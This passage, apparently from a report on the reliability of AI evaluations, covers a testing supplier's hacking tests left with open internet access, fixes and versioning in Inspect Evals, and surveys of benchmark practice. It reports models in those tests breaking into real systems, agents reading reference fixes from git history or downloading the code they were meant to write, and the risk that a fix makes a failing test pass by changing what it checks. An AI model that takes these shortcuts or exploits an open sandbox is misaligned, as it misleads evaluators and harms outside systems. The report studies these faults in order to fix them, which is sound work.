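Irregular writes that it normally checks whether a fictional company's name belongs to a real company or website, but missed this one through "human oversight". It adds that the site was not widely known. One of the lessons it lists is that somebody may register a matching web address after a test is built. Its evaluations typically involve thousands of simulations, and customers usually expect results in 48 to 72 hours.

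Irregular disabled the affected test and reviewed its logs. It promised more manual review, an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment, clearer documentation of each test's setup, and a new check of names before each run. It also plans a white paper on how to run such tests safely. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), citing an unnamed source, reported that Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it had a new way to contain them.

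In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects that Irregular gives three explanations for the matching name: a failed process, an unavoidable limitation and bad timing. He argues that only one can be the actual cause, and that checking names again would help only if the cause was bad timing.

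The first two seem somewhat compatible, because people are more likely to overlook an obscure website. But Woodward makes a good point about the remedy. If the website already existed when Irregular built the test, repeating the same check might well miss it again. Even a better check would leave the connection open, and the matching name would have been harmless without that connection.

The explanations of the connection are also hard to reconcile. OpenAI calls it a misconfiguration. Anthropic calls it both a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. Irregular writes that internet access was "unintentionally made available", but also that controlled access is sometimes critical for a realistic test. A wrong setting and a misunderstanding would need different fixes. An automatic check before each run could catch a wrong setting. But if Irregular left the connection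 open for realism while its customers assumed it was closed, the setting would have passed Irregular's own check, and the companies needed a written agreement about what the setting should be.

Woodward also complained that an outside reader could not check anything in Irregular's account, which has no total number of incidents and few dates. The Record contrasts this account with UK AISI's report on its own incident, which named the models, counted the events and said when they were detected. Irregular's account does include an assurance that the affected third parties were notified, so The Record seems mistaken in claiming that Irregular did not say whether they had been.

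Someone who read Irregular's August account could also reasonably have concluded that three developers were affected, when there were at least four. Irregular wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google did not comment until five weeks later. Irregular now says that it had told all the relevant developers in late July. Earlier in August, a spokesperson had declined to say whether any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

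### What outsiders can see of a closed supplier

Testers can use UK AISI's public changelog and issue page to work out whether an old run used a faulty version of Inspect, without contacting the institute. Irregular has no comparable public page for reporting faults. It notified its customers privately, and outsiders can't see which versions of its environments existed, when the connection became open, or whether the runs in January and May used the same configuration.

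Private notices can be quick. Irregular warned OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, whereas the maintainers of HAL took five weeks to reply to Liu's public report. Some secrecy is also legitimate, because public tasks can end up in a model's training data, and early publicity about an open environment or a poorly protected website could attract attackers. These are reasons to withhold the tasks and the victims' names, but they don't explain why a supplier that has repaired a fault couldn't publish version numbers, the dates of the fault and the number of customers affected.

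Open code alone would not have prevented the incidents either, because each organisation that uses Inspect configures its own sandboxes, and outsiders usually can't see those settings. An audit like Liu's also needs published run records. Records from hacking tests of unreleased models are often too sensitive to publish, so someone trusted has to examine them in private.

METR was supposed to do this for Anthropic's incidents. In September, Anthropic announced an agreement that gave METR wide access to transcripts and staff for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR had apparently not published its findings by 4 December 2026. Its November report on the company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* confirms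 that this report is separate from the incident investigation.

In the November report, METR writes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which gives some idea of how much an outside investigator may be able to publish. The incident report could be fuller, because transcripts of failed hacking tests may contain fewer commercial secrets than research records do. But it would cover Anthropic's runs, so it might reveal little about Irregular's other customers.

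We couldn't infer how common such faults are from this case, even with a complete account of it. We know about this fault because it did visible harm and a developer went looking. Suppliers with sound environments or undiscovered faults don't make the news. The figure of fewer than 1 in 10,000 doesn't help, because it measures how often models did damage in one supplier's simulations, not how often suppliers leave a connection open. The case can show how one supplier's fault affects more than one company. Competing companies with separate staff and models bought tests from the same supplier, and at least two of them told their models that there was no internet access when there was.

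### Tracing a fault back to old runs

Testing contracts usually cover one customer's engagement. The supplier has to report a problem if it affects that customer's data or test, but a fault found during another customer's test may fall outside the contract. A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, proposes that a supplier that finds a serious fault in a test environment should have to tell every customer whose runs used it, no matter whose test revealed the fault. A customer could also require the supplier to check its past runs against the faulty configuration and report which were affected.

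To make this possible, the supplier would keep a dated record of each run, including the version of the environment, the network access in force, the permitted targets, the model's safeguards, whether customers shared the system, and where the supplier stored the evidence. Without such records, a supplier has to reconstruct the history by hand, perhaps after deleting the logs. According to the commentary, the benefit would go to smaller customers, since large AI developers usually get this information from their suppliers already.

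These records would probably have saved Anthropic a lot of work. Its first search missed the January incident because the company did not know that those runs had internet access. A list of runs sorted by network access would have revealed them, but only if it recorded the access the models actually had. A list of intended settings would have shown every affected run as having no internet access. The simplest safeguard may be to have each run start by trying to reach an outside address and log the result.

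Both developers that published their own accounts are changing how they deal with suppliers. Anthropic has set requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without the usual protections against hacking. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests and to set up a clearer process for reporting incidents.

Contract terms like these would mostly protect the companies that sign them. They would not necessarily require anyone to warn organisations whose systems a model had broken into, or to inform the public. With the proposed clause in its contract, Google would still have learned of the fault in late July, and everyone else might not have learned of it until a newspaper reported it in September.

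## How errors are reported, fixed and versioned

Inspect Evals keeps a public, dated changelog of repairs to each of its tests. Outsiders had no such record in Irregular's case. But a repair doesn't correct scores already published or copies of the code in other projects.

### A repair to a hacking test

CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known security flaws in real programs. For each flaw, the model writes a proof-of-concept, an input that triggers the flaw when the program runs on it. Until 3 April 2026, the Inspect Evals version tested the wrong proof-of-concept, so a score didn't necessarily reflect the model's answer. Inspect Evals announced the fix in its changelog and warned that all earlier results were invalid.

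A contributor who fixes a test submits a pull request with a short changelog entry. Under Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy*, the entry names the test and, if the fix changes the test's version, gives the new number. Automated checks run on the code, and a maintainer reviews it. For each release, the maintainers collect the new entries, label the commit with a version number and publish the package, and users get the fix when they upgrade.

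The CyberGym entry doesn't cite an issue or pull request, whereas Inspect Evals' *CyberSecEval_2* links the January 2026 removal of some duplicate questions to pull request 957. The CyberGym page also has no score from the faulty version, so a reader can't tell whether the error raised or lowered scores, or by how much.

The version number gives a rough idea of how long the fault lasted. Cybench and several other tests got a new number in mid-February, when the maintainers changed their numbering system. CyberGym has no entry for that change, so the maintainers probably added the test later. If so, the fault lasted about six weeks at most.

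In May the maintainers ran GPT-4.1 on all 1,507 tasks with the corrected code. It reproduced 11.6% of the flaws, compared with 9.4% in the original paper. An earlier copy of the page, which already had the corrected version number, gave a result of 70% on ten tasks, which Inspect Evals labelled preliminary. Ten random tasks would produce a result that high only about once in 40,000 tries, but these ten weren't random, and the benchmark's authors had described five of them as easy. Even with the preliminary label, anyone who recorded only the test, version and score would have listed a very misleading score under the correct version number.

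The same page gave 0.483 as the standard error of the 70% pass rate, but 0.483 is the standard deviation of the ten results, seven passes and three failures. The standard error is 0.153.

### What a 50-question check can miss

New tests go through several checks before they enter Inspect Evals. Volunteers first write a plan, which a project manager and another volunteer review. They then work in pairs to check each other's code. Automated tests cover any custom tools and scorers. Reviewers read the logs to make sure a leading model or a person can complete the tasks. The contributor then compares a model's score, often on only part of the data, with the original authors' figure and investigates a gap of more than 5% (see section 1).

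Suppose that 5% means five percentage points, the model's true score is 50%, and the contributor can afford 50 random questions. The standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 7.1 points.

A perfect implementation would score within five points of the true figure only 52% of the time, so almost half of all checks would trigger a needless investigation. If a serious fault lowered the true score to 40%, the comparison would still miss it in 22% of checks, because the result would land within five points of 50%.

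A five-point margin is also too wide to catch some errors on tests where models score low. GPT-4.1's published score on CyberGym is 9.4%. A scorer that counted only half of the model's successes would give 4.7%, which is within five points and would pass even if the contributor ran every task.

Rare faults are even harder to catch this way. If a fault affects 2% of the questions, 36% of 50-question samples will contain no affected questions. A larger sample won't reveal a fault like the bold-type one in section 1 if the contributor checks with a model that writes plain letters.

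A gap that the check finds may have a harmless cause. Abbas and colleagues write that gaps are fairly common because benchmark papers often leave out settings such as the temperature. This is true, but a contributor whose work has a real fault can easily give the same explanation.

A more sensitive check would run the original scorer and the new one on the same stored replies, which requires no new runs. If a fault changes the result for 10% of replies, a comparison of 50 replies will contain at least one disagreement 99.5% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). The check would not reveal faults in the prompts or the sandbox, or faults carried over from the original scorer.

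The Inspect Evals maintainers also use AI for some of this work. They have written instructions for an AI assistant to prepare evaluation reports and search trajectories for problems, with Claude Code writing new search programs for each test. When an automated test fails, the assistant can write a fix and submit it as a pull request. A reviewer still has to confirm that the fix is correct, because sometimes the easiest way to make a failing test pass is to change what it checks.

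### What a version number covers

Each test in Inspect Evals has a version made up of a number and a letter, such as 3-A. According to Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning*, the number goes up when a change could mean that a model's scores are no longer comparable with earlier ones. The letter advances when a change, such as renaming an option, affects how users call the test.

The table lists some recent changes. The last column is inferred from the descriptions of the changes and assumes that the tester kept a result for each question.

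| Change in 2026 | What went up | How to compare old and new scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3CB: turn limit corrected | number | run the models again |
| MLE-Bench: more time for each task | number and letter | run the models again |
| Cybench: one task removed | number | leave that task out of the old results |
| Cybench: support for more kinds of sandbox | letter | no adjustment needed in the same sandbox |
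| Several tests: new numbering system | number | no adjustment needed |

3CB is a hacking benchmark with 11 tasks. The code mistakenly used each task's limit on turns as a limit on submitted answers, according to Inspect Evals' *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*. An agent meant to have ten turns, for example, could submit ten answers and take more than ten turns, which would tend to raise its score. The maintainers fixed this on 1 May. Ten days earlier, they had replaced the default agent because the old one could get stuck in a loop when a content filter kept stopping its replies. That change may well have introduced the turn-limit error, since the changelog describes the error as a problem with the new agent.

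The page lists a success rate of 82% for GPT-4o on 3CB, compared with an average of 73% in the original paper. It doesn't give the version or date of the run, so readers can't tell whether the 82% score came before or after either repair.

If a test has a single version number, it goes up whether the maintainers have changed the data, the prompts, the scorer or the environment, and users have to read the changelog to find out which. Separate version numbers for the four parts would be more useful, because testers would know when they could re-grade existing runs, using the command in UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow*, and when they had to pay for new ones.

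The package that contains all the tests has its own three-part version number. A corrected scorer counts as a "patch", the smallest kind of change, even if it means that earlier scores on a test can't be compared with new ones. Someone who saw only the package version change from, say, 1.2.3 to 1.2.4 would reasonably assume that nothing important had happened.

A change of letter can also make scores harder to compare. Since June, Cybench has accepted any kind of sandbox, so two testers with the same version may now run it on quite different computers. In Anthropic's experiment in section 5, extra memory alone raised scores by several points.

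LM Eval uses a simpler scheme that gives each task one version number. The number goes up when a change makes new scores incomparable with old ones, and the software prints it beside the score. Inspect Evals also uses a letter, to distinguish changes that break a user's commands from changes that affect the results.

Testers can repeat an old run by pinning the version, which means installing exactly the code used before. Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* explains how to find the right commit for MLE-Bench, which enters agents in machine-learning competitions. In its example, GPT-4o won a medal in 18.2% of competitions with the old version and 31.8% with the new one. The guide attributes the gain to the extra time the new version gives each task. But the percentages fit a set of 22 competitions, so the gain is only three medals. With standard errors of 8 and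 10 percentage points, it could easily be due to chance.

Even when a test's code is pinned, other things it depends on can change. The developers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 had pinned the containers for its tasks, but agents could also download files from the internet, and nine tasks broke when those files changed. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that some tasks in SWE-bench Verified fail occasionally because their tests contact websites that don't always respond.

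Log formats can change too. In *Position*, Gilda and Gilda (2026) report revising the format of their harness's results 13 times in five weeks. An analysis script written for the old format could compare scores that meant different things without warning.

### The answers in SWE-bench's history

In September 2025, Jacob Kahn, a researcher at Meta, reported on SWE-bench's issue page that models could look up the answers. Each task gives the model a copy of a software project with its history, and some copies also contained later commits, including the fix. A model could list these with an ordinary command, `git log --all`. In one run, a model found that the developers of pytest, a testing tool, had already fixed the bug in a later version, and it applied the same fix.

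SWE-bench's developers had written code to remove the later commits and believed that it worked. They released corrected containers and said that only recent models had used the loophole, and only in a tiny fraction of runs. They may have been right, but at that point there had been only one quick, preliminary search of existing runs.

In November, SWE-bench (2025) published a check for submissions that contained the reference solution word for word. The check would miss a model that read the answer and rewrote it, and might flag a model that worked out a one-line fix on its own.

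The best measurements of the effect come from two related benchmarks with the same fault. Researchers ran the same models on each benchmark with and without the later commits.

| Benchmark | Model | Change in score after cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.7 | −8.0 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Kimi 2.6 | −5.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Qwen 3.6-flash | −2.0 |
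| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | −6.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.4 | −3.3 |

The smaller drops could be due to chance, since scores on these tests vary by a few points from run to run. But none of the eight models in the Multilingual comparison scored higher after the cleanup, and the SWE-Bench Pro trajectories show models reading the answers. Opus 4.6 opened the commit containing the reference solution in 4.7% of tasks, and GPT-5.4 did so in 5.3%. GPT-5.4 lost fewer points, perhaps because it would have solved more of those tasks anyway.

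Any drop in other models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro was too small for the researchers to distinguish from noise, so the leak distorted comparisons between models as well as scores. It may also have exaggerated progress. If newer models look at the history and older ones never did, the newer scores are too high and the older ones are roughly right.

The fix to SWE-bench didn't reach the projects that had borrowed its design. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), the source of the Multilingual figures, reports that the code for building containers removed later commits from Python projects, but for projects in other languages it only cut the link to the online copy, which left those commits on the local disk.

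Someone reported the leak in SWE-Bench Pro in 2025, according to *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* by Poolside, a company that develops coding models. Poolside later encountered the same fault, and the public containers still had it in June 2026, according to *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*.

The fault then appeared in a new benchmark, *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can diagnose bugs in distributed systems, programs that run on many computers at once. Its developers found agents searching the commit history for the fix, helped by folder names that contained the original issue number. After the developers removed the later commits and renamed the folders, suspicious attempts by GPT-5.4 fell from 102 out of 360 to 4.

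A model with internet access can still look up the answer after local history is removed. NIST found OpenAI's o3 downloading the latest version of a library from GitHub to read the code it was supposed to write, and is changing its own version of the test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a setup that blocks both routes by deleting all history after the original issue and running the container without network access.

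In the second model in section 3, a repair reaches all users at once. That model doesn't describe benchmarks that copy each other's methods, because each project may have to find the fault for itself.

### Who does the repairs

Many repairs depend on people outside the team that maintains a tool. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1, which corrected 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Many of these corrections came from users' reports, and work by the Chinese AI developer Z.AI contributed to 11 of the corrections. One task asked for a query in PostgreSQL, a database language, but its tests required a different language. Eight tasks allowed too little memory, time or other resources for at least one valid solution.

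Most of the agents tested scored higher on the new version, and Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, at 12.1%. The maintainers thanked Anthropic, among other organisations, for its help. There's no sign that Anthropic did anything improper, and developers are well placed to notice when their model fails a task because the task is faulty. But they have much less reason to report a task that their model passes too easily. If maintainers rely on developers' reports, they will tend to correct more of the faults that lower scores than of those that raise them.

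Maintainers don't always have time for the error reports they get. HAL's maintainers took five weeks to answer Liu, and τ²-bench's had not replied after two months. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, jonathanpgabor writes that researchers often repair a new benchmark at first and then "leave it to rot", and calls for paid maintenance and more recognition for maintainers. A researcher usually gains more from publishing a new benchmark than from spending a month on the issues reported in someone else's.

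### Public or private questions

Outsiders can report faults only in material they can see. Kahn and the users of Terminal-Bench worked with public tasks. Most of FrontierMath is private, and Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems only after reviewing the benchmark again.

When test questions are public, models may train on them. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025) found that models were about six times better at locating the files to edit in SWE-bench Verified than in comparable tasks from elsewhere, even when given no information about the projects. The simplest explanation is that they had seen the tasks in training.

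Not every public test shows such clear signs of this. In *DistDebug-Bench*, agents did about equally well on old and recent bugs, although people have had longer to discuss the old ones online. GPT-5.4 scored zero when it received only a project's name and an issue number. This is mildly reassuring, but a model may have memorized a repair without its issue number.

Private questions are also harder to use because their owners restrict access in different ways, which makes it difficult for Inspect Evals to get results on them. Abbas and colleagues propose a single trusted procedure for running models on private questions. This would make private tests easier to use, but checking them would be no easier unless whoever ran the procedure also had permission to look for faults in the questions.

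Test developers can also publish the questions but withhold the solutions. NIST found that its AI system for reading transcripts was better at spotting shortcuts when it had the intended solution to each task. NIST suggests sharing solutions only on request, to keep them out of training data. This would help auditors and barely inconvenience ordinary users, although, judging by SWE-bench, a solution can remain available elsewhere.

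A benchmark can also have a public part and a private part, as the ARC-AGI puzzles do. If the developer split the questions at random and has not changed the private ones since, auditors can estimate the private part's error rate from the public part's. For example, if they find errors in 10% of 200 public questions, the error rate in 200 private ones is probably between 4% and 16%. With a random split, a model that scores much better on the public part than on the private part has probably seen some of the public questions before.

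### Repair, freeze or retire

When people find faults in a benchmark, its maintainers can correct it, leave it unchanged so that scores remain comparable, or advise everyone to stop using it.

The post by jonathanpgabor argues for frequent small repairs, because nobody expects software to be bug-free on release and a version that corrects a few tasks requires new runs only for those tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.1 would require new runs for 28 of 89 tasks, or 31% of the cost of a full set of runs if the tasks cost about the same.

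A reader who maintains benchmarks for a living replied that this underestimates the work. Rerunning old models is slow, and developers often withdraw them, so some old scores can never be updated. The reader added that a benchmark is useful largely because it doesn't change, and that this benefit is lost if people have to check which month's version produced each score.

Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* says a tester can either run the old models on the new version or run the new model on the old version. The second option is often cheaper, because there may be many old models and only one new one, but the old version's fault still affects the results.

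A fault that affects all models about equally does little harm to comparisons between them, but it still distorts comparisons with a capability threshold (section 3). Leaving the SWE-bench leak unfixed would have distorted both kinds of comparison, because only the models that looked up answers gained points.

Different groups can also correct the same benchmark separately, as two recently did with SWE-Bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) had experts audit every task. The other version, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, started from faults that people had already reported, corrected 102 tasks and blocked access to sites that host code. The full audit is more likely to find faults that nobody has noticed. There are now three versions of the benchmark, including the original, so a score reported without its version is hard to interpret.

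Retiring a benchmark avoids these problems only if a better one replaces it. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified in favour of SWE-Bench Pro and then found that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken. Epoch AI labels Verified "Flawed" but keeps its results available, using the 484 of 500 tasks that it could validate on its own systems. Epoch also upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, so readers comparing models have to allow for that change too.

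Repairing a flawed evaluation seems the best choice for most safety decisions. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs the most accurate score for that model, and can do without new scores for its predecessors. People who study trends also need the old series of scores. They could run a few models on both versions of the evaluation and use the differences to estimate how much of an apparent gain came from the repair, provided the repair affects other models in roughly the same way.

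### Scores that expire

Even with careful versioning, old scores remain in papers and system cards, whose readers may never see the changelog. Gilda and Gilda propose publishing every score with a label for the strength of the evidence, the conditions it applies to, and an expiry date, after which the score would count as uncertain rather than wrong. Ratings by crowd workers might last weeks and a controlled study with people months, while a mathematical proof would never expire.

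The main reason for the proposal is that models gradually learn public tests. The paper cites an estimate that a fixed set of questions becomes unreliable after six to twelve months. It also responds to the objection that teams might rerun a test just to get a later date, saying that weak evidence would keep its low rating however recent it was. The proposal is still untested, and the paper leaves open how fast scores lose their value, as a question for future research.

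An expiry date on test results is better suited to the gradual problem of models being trained on public questions than to software faults. The CyberGym results were invalid because of a fault already present when testers produced them, so an expiry date several months away would have left them looking valid in the meantime. Rerunning the test with the same faulty code would have produced another wrong score with a later expiry date.

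For faults of this kind, a score could be treated as outdated when the test's version number goes up. Inspect's logs already record the version, so if publishers included it with their scores, a program could compare the scores with the changelog and mark the outdated ones. The program would flag some scores unnecessarily, including every score from before the new numbering system in February. It would also depend on somebody finding the fault first, so the CyberGym scores would have had no warning until 3 April.

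## Surveys of benchmark practice and the standards now proposed

Version numbers mostly help people who already have a score. Several groups have tried to prevent faults by writing lists of good practice for building, running and reporting tests. Some have also scored existing benchmarks and software against their lists.

### BetterBench's 46 criteria

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria drawn from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. A benchmark got 15 points for meeting a criterion fully, 10 for meeting it partly, 5 for mentioning it without meeting it, and 0 otherwise. Reuel and colleagues consider an average of 10 reasonably good.

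| Stage | Example of a criterion | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Design | experts in the subject took part | 10.8 |
| Implementation | a script reproduces the first published results | 6.2 |
| Documentation | the paper reports statistical significance | 10.1 |
| Maintenance | users have a way to report faults | 9.6 |

Seventeen of the 24 benchmarks had no easy-to-run script for reproducing their original results, and another four had scripts that reproduced only some of them. Fourteen reported neither repeated runs of the same model nor any measure of uncertainty. Only three displayed a build status, which shows whether the latest version of the code passed its automatic tests.

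MMLU got the lowest overall score, 5.5, and the science benchmark GPQA got 11.0. Developers often reported the two side by side without mentioning the difference in quality. Reuel and colleagues also criticise Inspect for including both, because governments may rely on the framework. This criticism seems a little harsh, since people need MMLU to check old results, but a framework could easily show a quality rating beside each test.

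The survey dates from 2024, so it offers little evidence about today's tests of agents. Reuel and colleagues also recommend giving corrected tasks a new version number, a practice that turned out to matter a great deal. They did not score benchmarks on it, because they excluded practices that depend on context or are hard for outsiders to verify. A benchmark could therefore get full marks even if its maintainers changed the questions without changing the version.

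### A checklist for tests of agents

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for tests in which a model acts over many steps. It has three parts. The first covers the tasks, which an agent should be able to solve if and only if it has the ability in question. The second covers scoring, which should pass an agent if and only if it solved the task. The third covers how developers report results.

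Zhu and colleagues recommend designing tasks so that leftover data is cleared between runs, the answers are out of the agent's reach, and the environment is frozen when the benchmark is released. They also suggest writing a program that solves each task, to prove that it can be solved. If agents fail easy tasks in a pilot run, those tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard ones, there may be a shortcut. One check on the scoring is whether a program that searches for the right phrase would also accept that phrase after the word "not".

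They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found flawed tasks in seven, flawed scoring in seven, and shortcomings in the reporting of all ten. On TAU-bench's airline tasks, an agent that returned empty replies passed 38% of the time, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. Some of these tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline doesn't allow customers to change, so an agent that does nothing passes them. On SWE-Lancer, a software benchmark, an agent could score 100% without completing any tasks.

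KernelBench, which tests whether models can write fast code for graphics processors, overestimated their success rate by 31 percentage points. It compares the model's program with a correct one on random inputs, but the inputs were not varied enough. For example, if a program should turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive numbers unchanged, but all the inputs are negative, a program that always returns zero will pass.

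The checklist's main trial was on CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit publicly listed vulnerabilities in web applications. Zhu and colleagues report that the checklist reduced overestimation by 33 percentage points, and that cybersecurity experts confirmed this. *CyberEvolver* (2026) gives approximate scores from before and after the repairs on two measures of success.

| Best result on CVE-Bench | Measure | Before | After |
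|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (slipping commands into a database query) | stricter | 29% | 7% |
| SQL injection | more generous | 57.5% | 12.5% |
| Making the target contact an outside service | stricter | 8% | 7% |
| Making the target contact an outside service | more generous | 22.5% | 12.5% |

The drop ranges from 1 point to 45, so 33 is a poor guide to how wrong any particular score was. The repairs went into version 2.0 of CVE-Bench. Version 2.1.0 then stopped counting an arbitrary file upload as a success and instead required the agent to run its own code on the target. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex includes a CVE-Bench result, and comparing it with an older score requires knowing which version produced each.

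### Failed runs that nobody counts

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, passes 60 and fails 20, and the software crashes on the other 20. The score is 60% if crashes count as failures and 75% if the software drops them. Either rule may be reasonable, but a reader who sees only the score can't tell which one applied.

*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined how 50 popular repositories for testing and training models handle failed or skipped runs. None reported the number of these runs beside the main score. The paper made 51 assessments because one repository handled failures in two ways. In 31, the software dropped failed runs without showing a count. In 11, it included serious failures in the score, and in nine it logged them somewhere else.

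Masters and colleagues also collected 37 cases in which two programs gave different figures for the same or closely matched work. In one, the choice of prompt template changed MMLU scores by up to 24.6 points. In another, stored text in requests to Anthropic's models was counted in two ways, and one token total was twice the other. They searched public documentation and issue threads for disagreements, so the list doesn't show how often programs disagree.

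They propose publishing a "rollout card" with each score. A rollout is one attempt at a task. The card contains the full record of the attempts, the rule used to turn them into a score, and a "drops manifest", which lists the runs and details left out of the calculation. If part of the record is withheld because it is private or dangerous, the card lists what is missing and why. A company that tests a model's hacking ability could therefore publish the number of crashed runs without publishing the attacks.

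Masters and colleagues reanalysed existing records to show how such records can be used. In GAP, a set of tests for the safe use of tools, 20.6% of the responses certified as safe came from agents that had made forbidden tool calls. When they rescored stored results under different rules, scores changed by up to 20.9 points, and on TAU-bench, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swapped ranks under a different scorer.

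The figure of 20.9 is the gap between 34.2% and 13.3%, the pass rates on MLE-Bench under two different definitions of success. Neither definition is necessarily faulty, but someone who compared scores without knowing the definitions could mistake the gap for a difference between models.

### Guidance from governments

AI 800-2, NIST's initial draft of a voluntary guide to automated benchmark tests, is the US government's main document on the subject. NIST took comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. The guide divides testing into three stages. In the first, testers define their objectives (Practice 1.1) and choose benchmarks that meet them (Practice 1.2).

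In a comment on the draft, researchers at Princeton University argued that testers should measure reliability as well as accuracy. An agent that always passes the same half of the tasks and one that passes every task half the time both have an accuracy of 50%. If each attempts every task five times, the first passes half of the tasks on all five attempts and the second only about 3% (0.5⁵). This is a good reason to report more than an average, but it concerns the reliability of the agent, not the scorer, and an unreliable scorer could make a consistent agent look erratic.

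The draft already has some influence outside the United States. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, 2026) refers people who test agents to AI 800-2 and to Zhu and colleagues' checklist for advice on scaffolds and sandboxes.

CAISI, the NIST centre that wrote the draft, has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November 2026 it released another initial draft, on measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task, with comments open until 22 February. NIST announced the new draft in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

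The centre also helps to create tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or bad purposes. Experts assembled the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale AI keeps the data private so that models can't learn it, which also makes it hard for outsiders to apply a public checklist. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are for public benchmarks and that private ones need further work.

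UK AISI offers its Engineering Playbook (see section 2) as a template for other organisations' testing platforms. The part on connecting to models describes how to keep calls to model providers open to audit. A record of these calls would help testers notice when the wrong model has answered, as happened with 2,000 answers in the safety experiment in section 5.

European law also relies on benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues cite Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which sets out when a general-purpose model counts as posing a systemic risk. If a benchmark contributes to that decision, its faults can affect a developer's legal duties as well as its reputation.

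### A warning about default settings

*Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, an October 2026 survey by Felix Chen and colleagues, covers the risks of shared software more directly. According to Liu, the survey describes harnesses, automatic scorers and sandboxes as new things to examine. Chen and colleagues recommend version control for every part of a benchmark and warn that a widely adopted framework concentrates the influence of its default metrics.

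Defaults are influential because most users never change them. If a popular framework drops crashed runs by default, hundreds of published scores may exclude those runs, even though few testers chose to exclude them.

In their survey, dated 19 October, Chen and colleagues cite HAL's standard way of reporting costs as a benefit of shared infrastructure. Liu had found that HAL counted some of those costs twice, and HAL's team had added notes about the fault to its website two weeks before the survey's date. Several of HAL's creators worked on the survey. If they could overlook the notes, or not think them worth mentioning, users with no connection to the project are unlikely to do better.

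### What each proposal would have testers record

| Item | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Versions | NAAIMES: a three-part number for each test, with the code commit, model version and settings. Liu: the exact scorer and task data behind each score. |
| Records of runs | Masters and colleagues: the full record, the scoring rule and a list of what it left out. Reuel and colleagues: a script that reproduces the results. |
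| Failed runs | Masters and colleagues: the status of every run. Liu: the share of runs that reached the scorer. Zhu and colleagues: stop the test if an outside service fails. |
| Fault reports | Reuel and colleagues: a public channel and a named contact. |
| Notice to users | Liu: a file of known errors inside the dataset itself. |

The recommendations give the most detail on versions and records, and the least on warning people who have already used a faulty result. Liu's machine-readable error file would list the affected records and how to correct them. It would reach everyone who downloads the data after the correction, but not earlier users. The contract clause in section 7 would reach a supplier's past customers, but not the public.

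Liu also recommends publishing the changes to each task whenever somebody re-grades old runs. τ²-bench has gone further with version 2.0.0, whose results appear on a separate page of the leaderboard with a warning not to compare them with earlier ones.

### Would the checks have caught the known faults?

The last column of this table is a judgement based on how each fault arose.

| Fault | Closest recommended check | Would it have worked? |
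|---|---|---|
| Scorers that misread bold letters or the word "I" | try equivalent ways of writing the answer | probably |
| CyberGym scoring the wrong proof-of-concept | run a known solution, then an empty answer | probably |
| Answers in SWE-bench's project history | keep answers out of the agent's reach | only if someone searched every container |
| HAL's scorer skipping half of an agent's conversations | report the share of runs scored | yes |
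| HAL's double costs | compare the total with a count of outermost calls | yes |
| Wrong answers in FrontierMath | check every answer | partly, since the first reviewers missed many |
| The unintended penalty in METR's curve fitting | publish the code and data | only if someone recalculated the results separately |
| Irregular's open internet connection | freeze and document the environment | no, unless someone tested the connection |

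Liu designed the two checks marked "yes" after finding the faults, so we would expect them to catch those faults, and they may do less well on others. Still, it helps that the software prints a number for every run, because people can check it without first suspecting a problem.

Checks on a benchmark's design can't catch faults in the software that later runs it. Liu points out that a benchmark could pass Zhu and colleagues' checklist even if its leaderboard had all the faults found in HAL and τ²-bench. Even complete records don't always reveal such faults. HAL stored the scorer's actions as the agent's, and a rollout card made from those files would have contained the same mistake. The card would also need a label on each action showing whether the agent, the simulated user or the scorer took it, which is another of Liu's recommendations.

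A script that reproduces published results has a similar weakness, because it can reproduce their errors too. Before March 2026, anyone who ran METR's code on its data would have got the published numbers, including the effect of the penalty.

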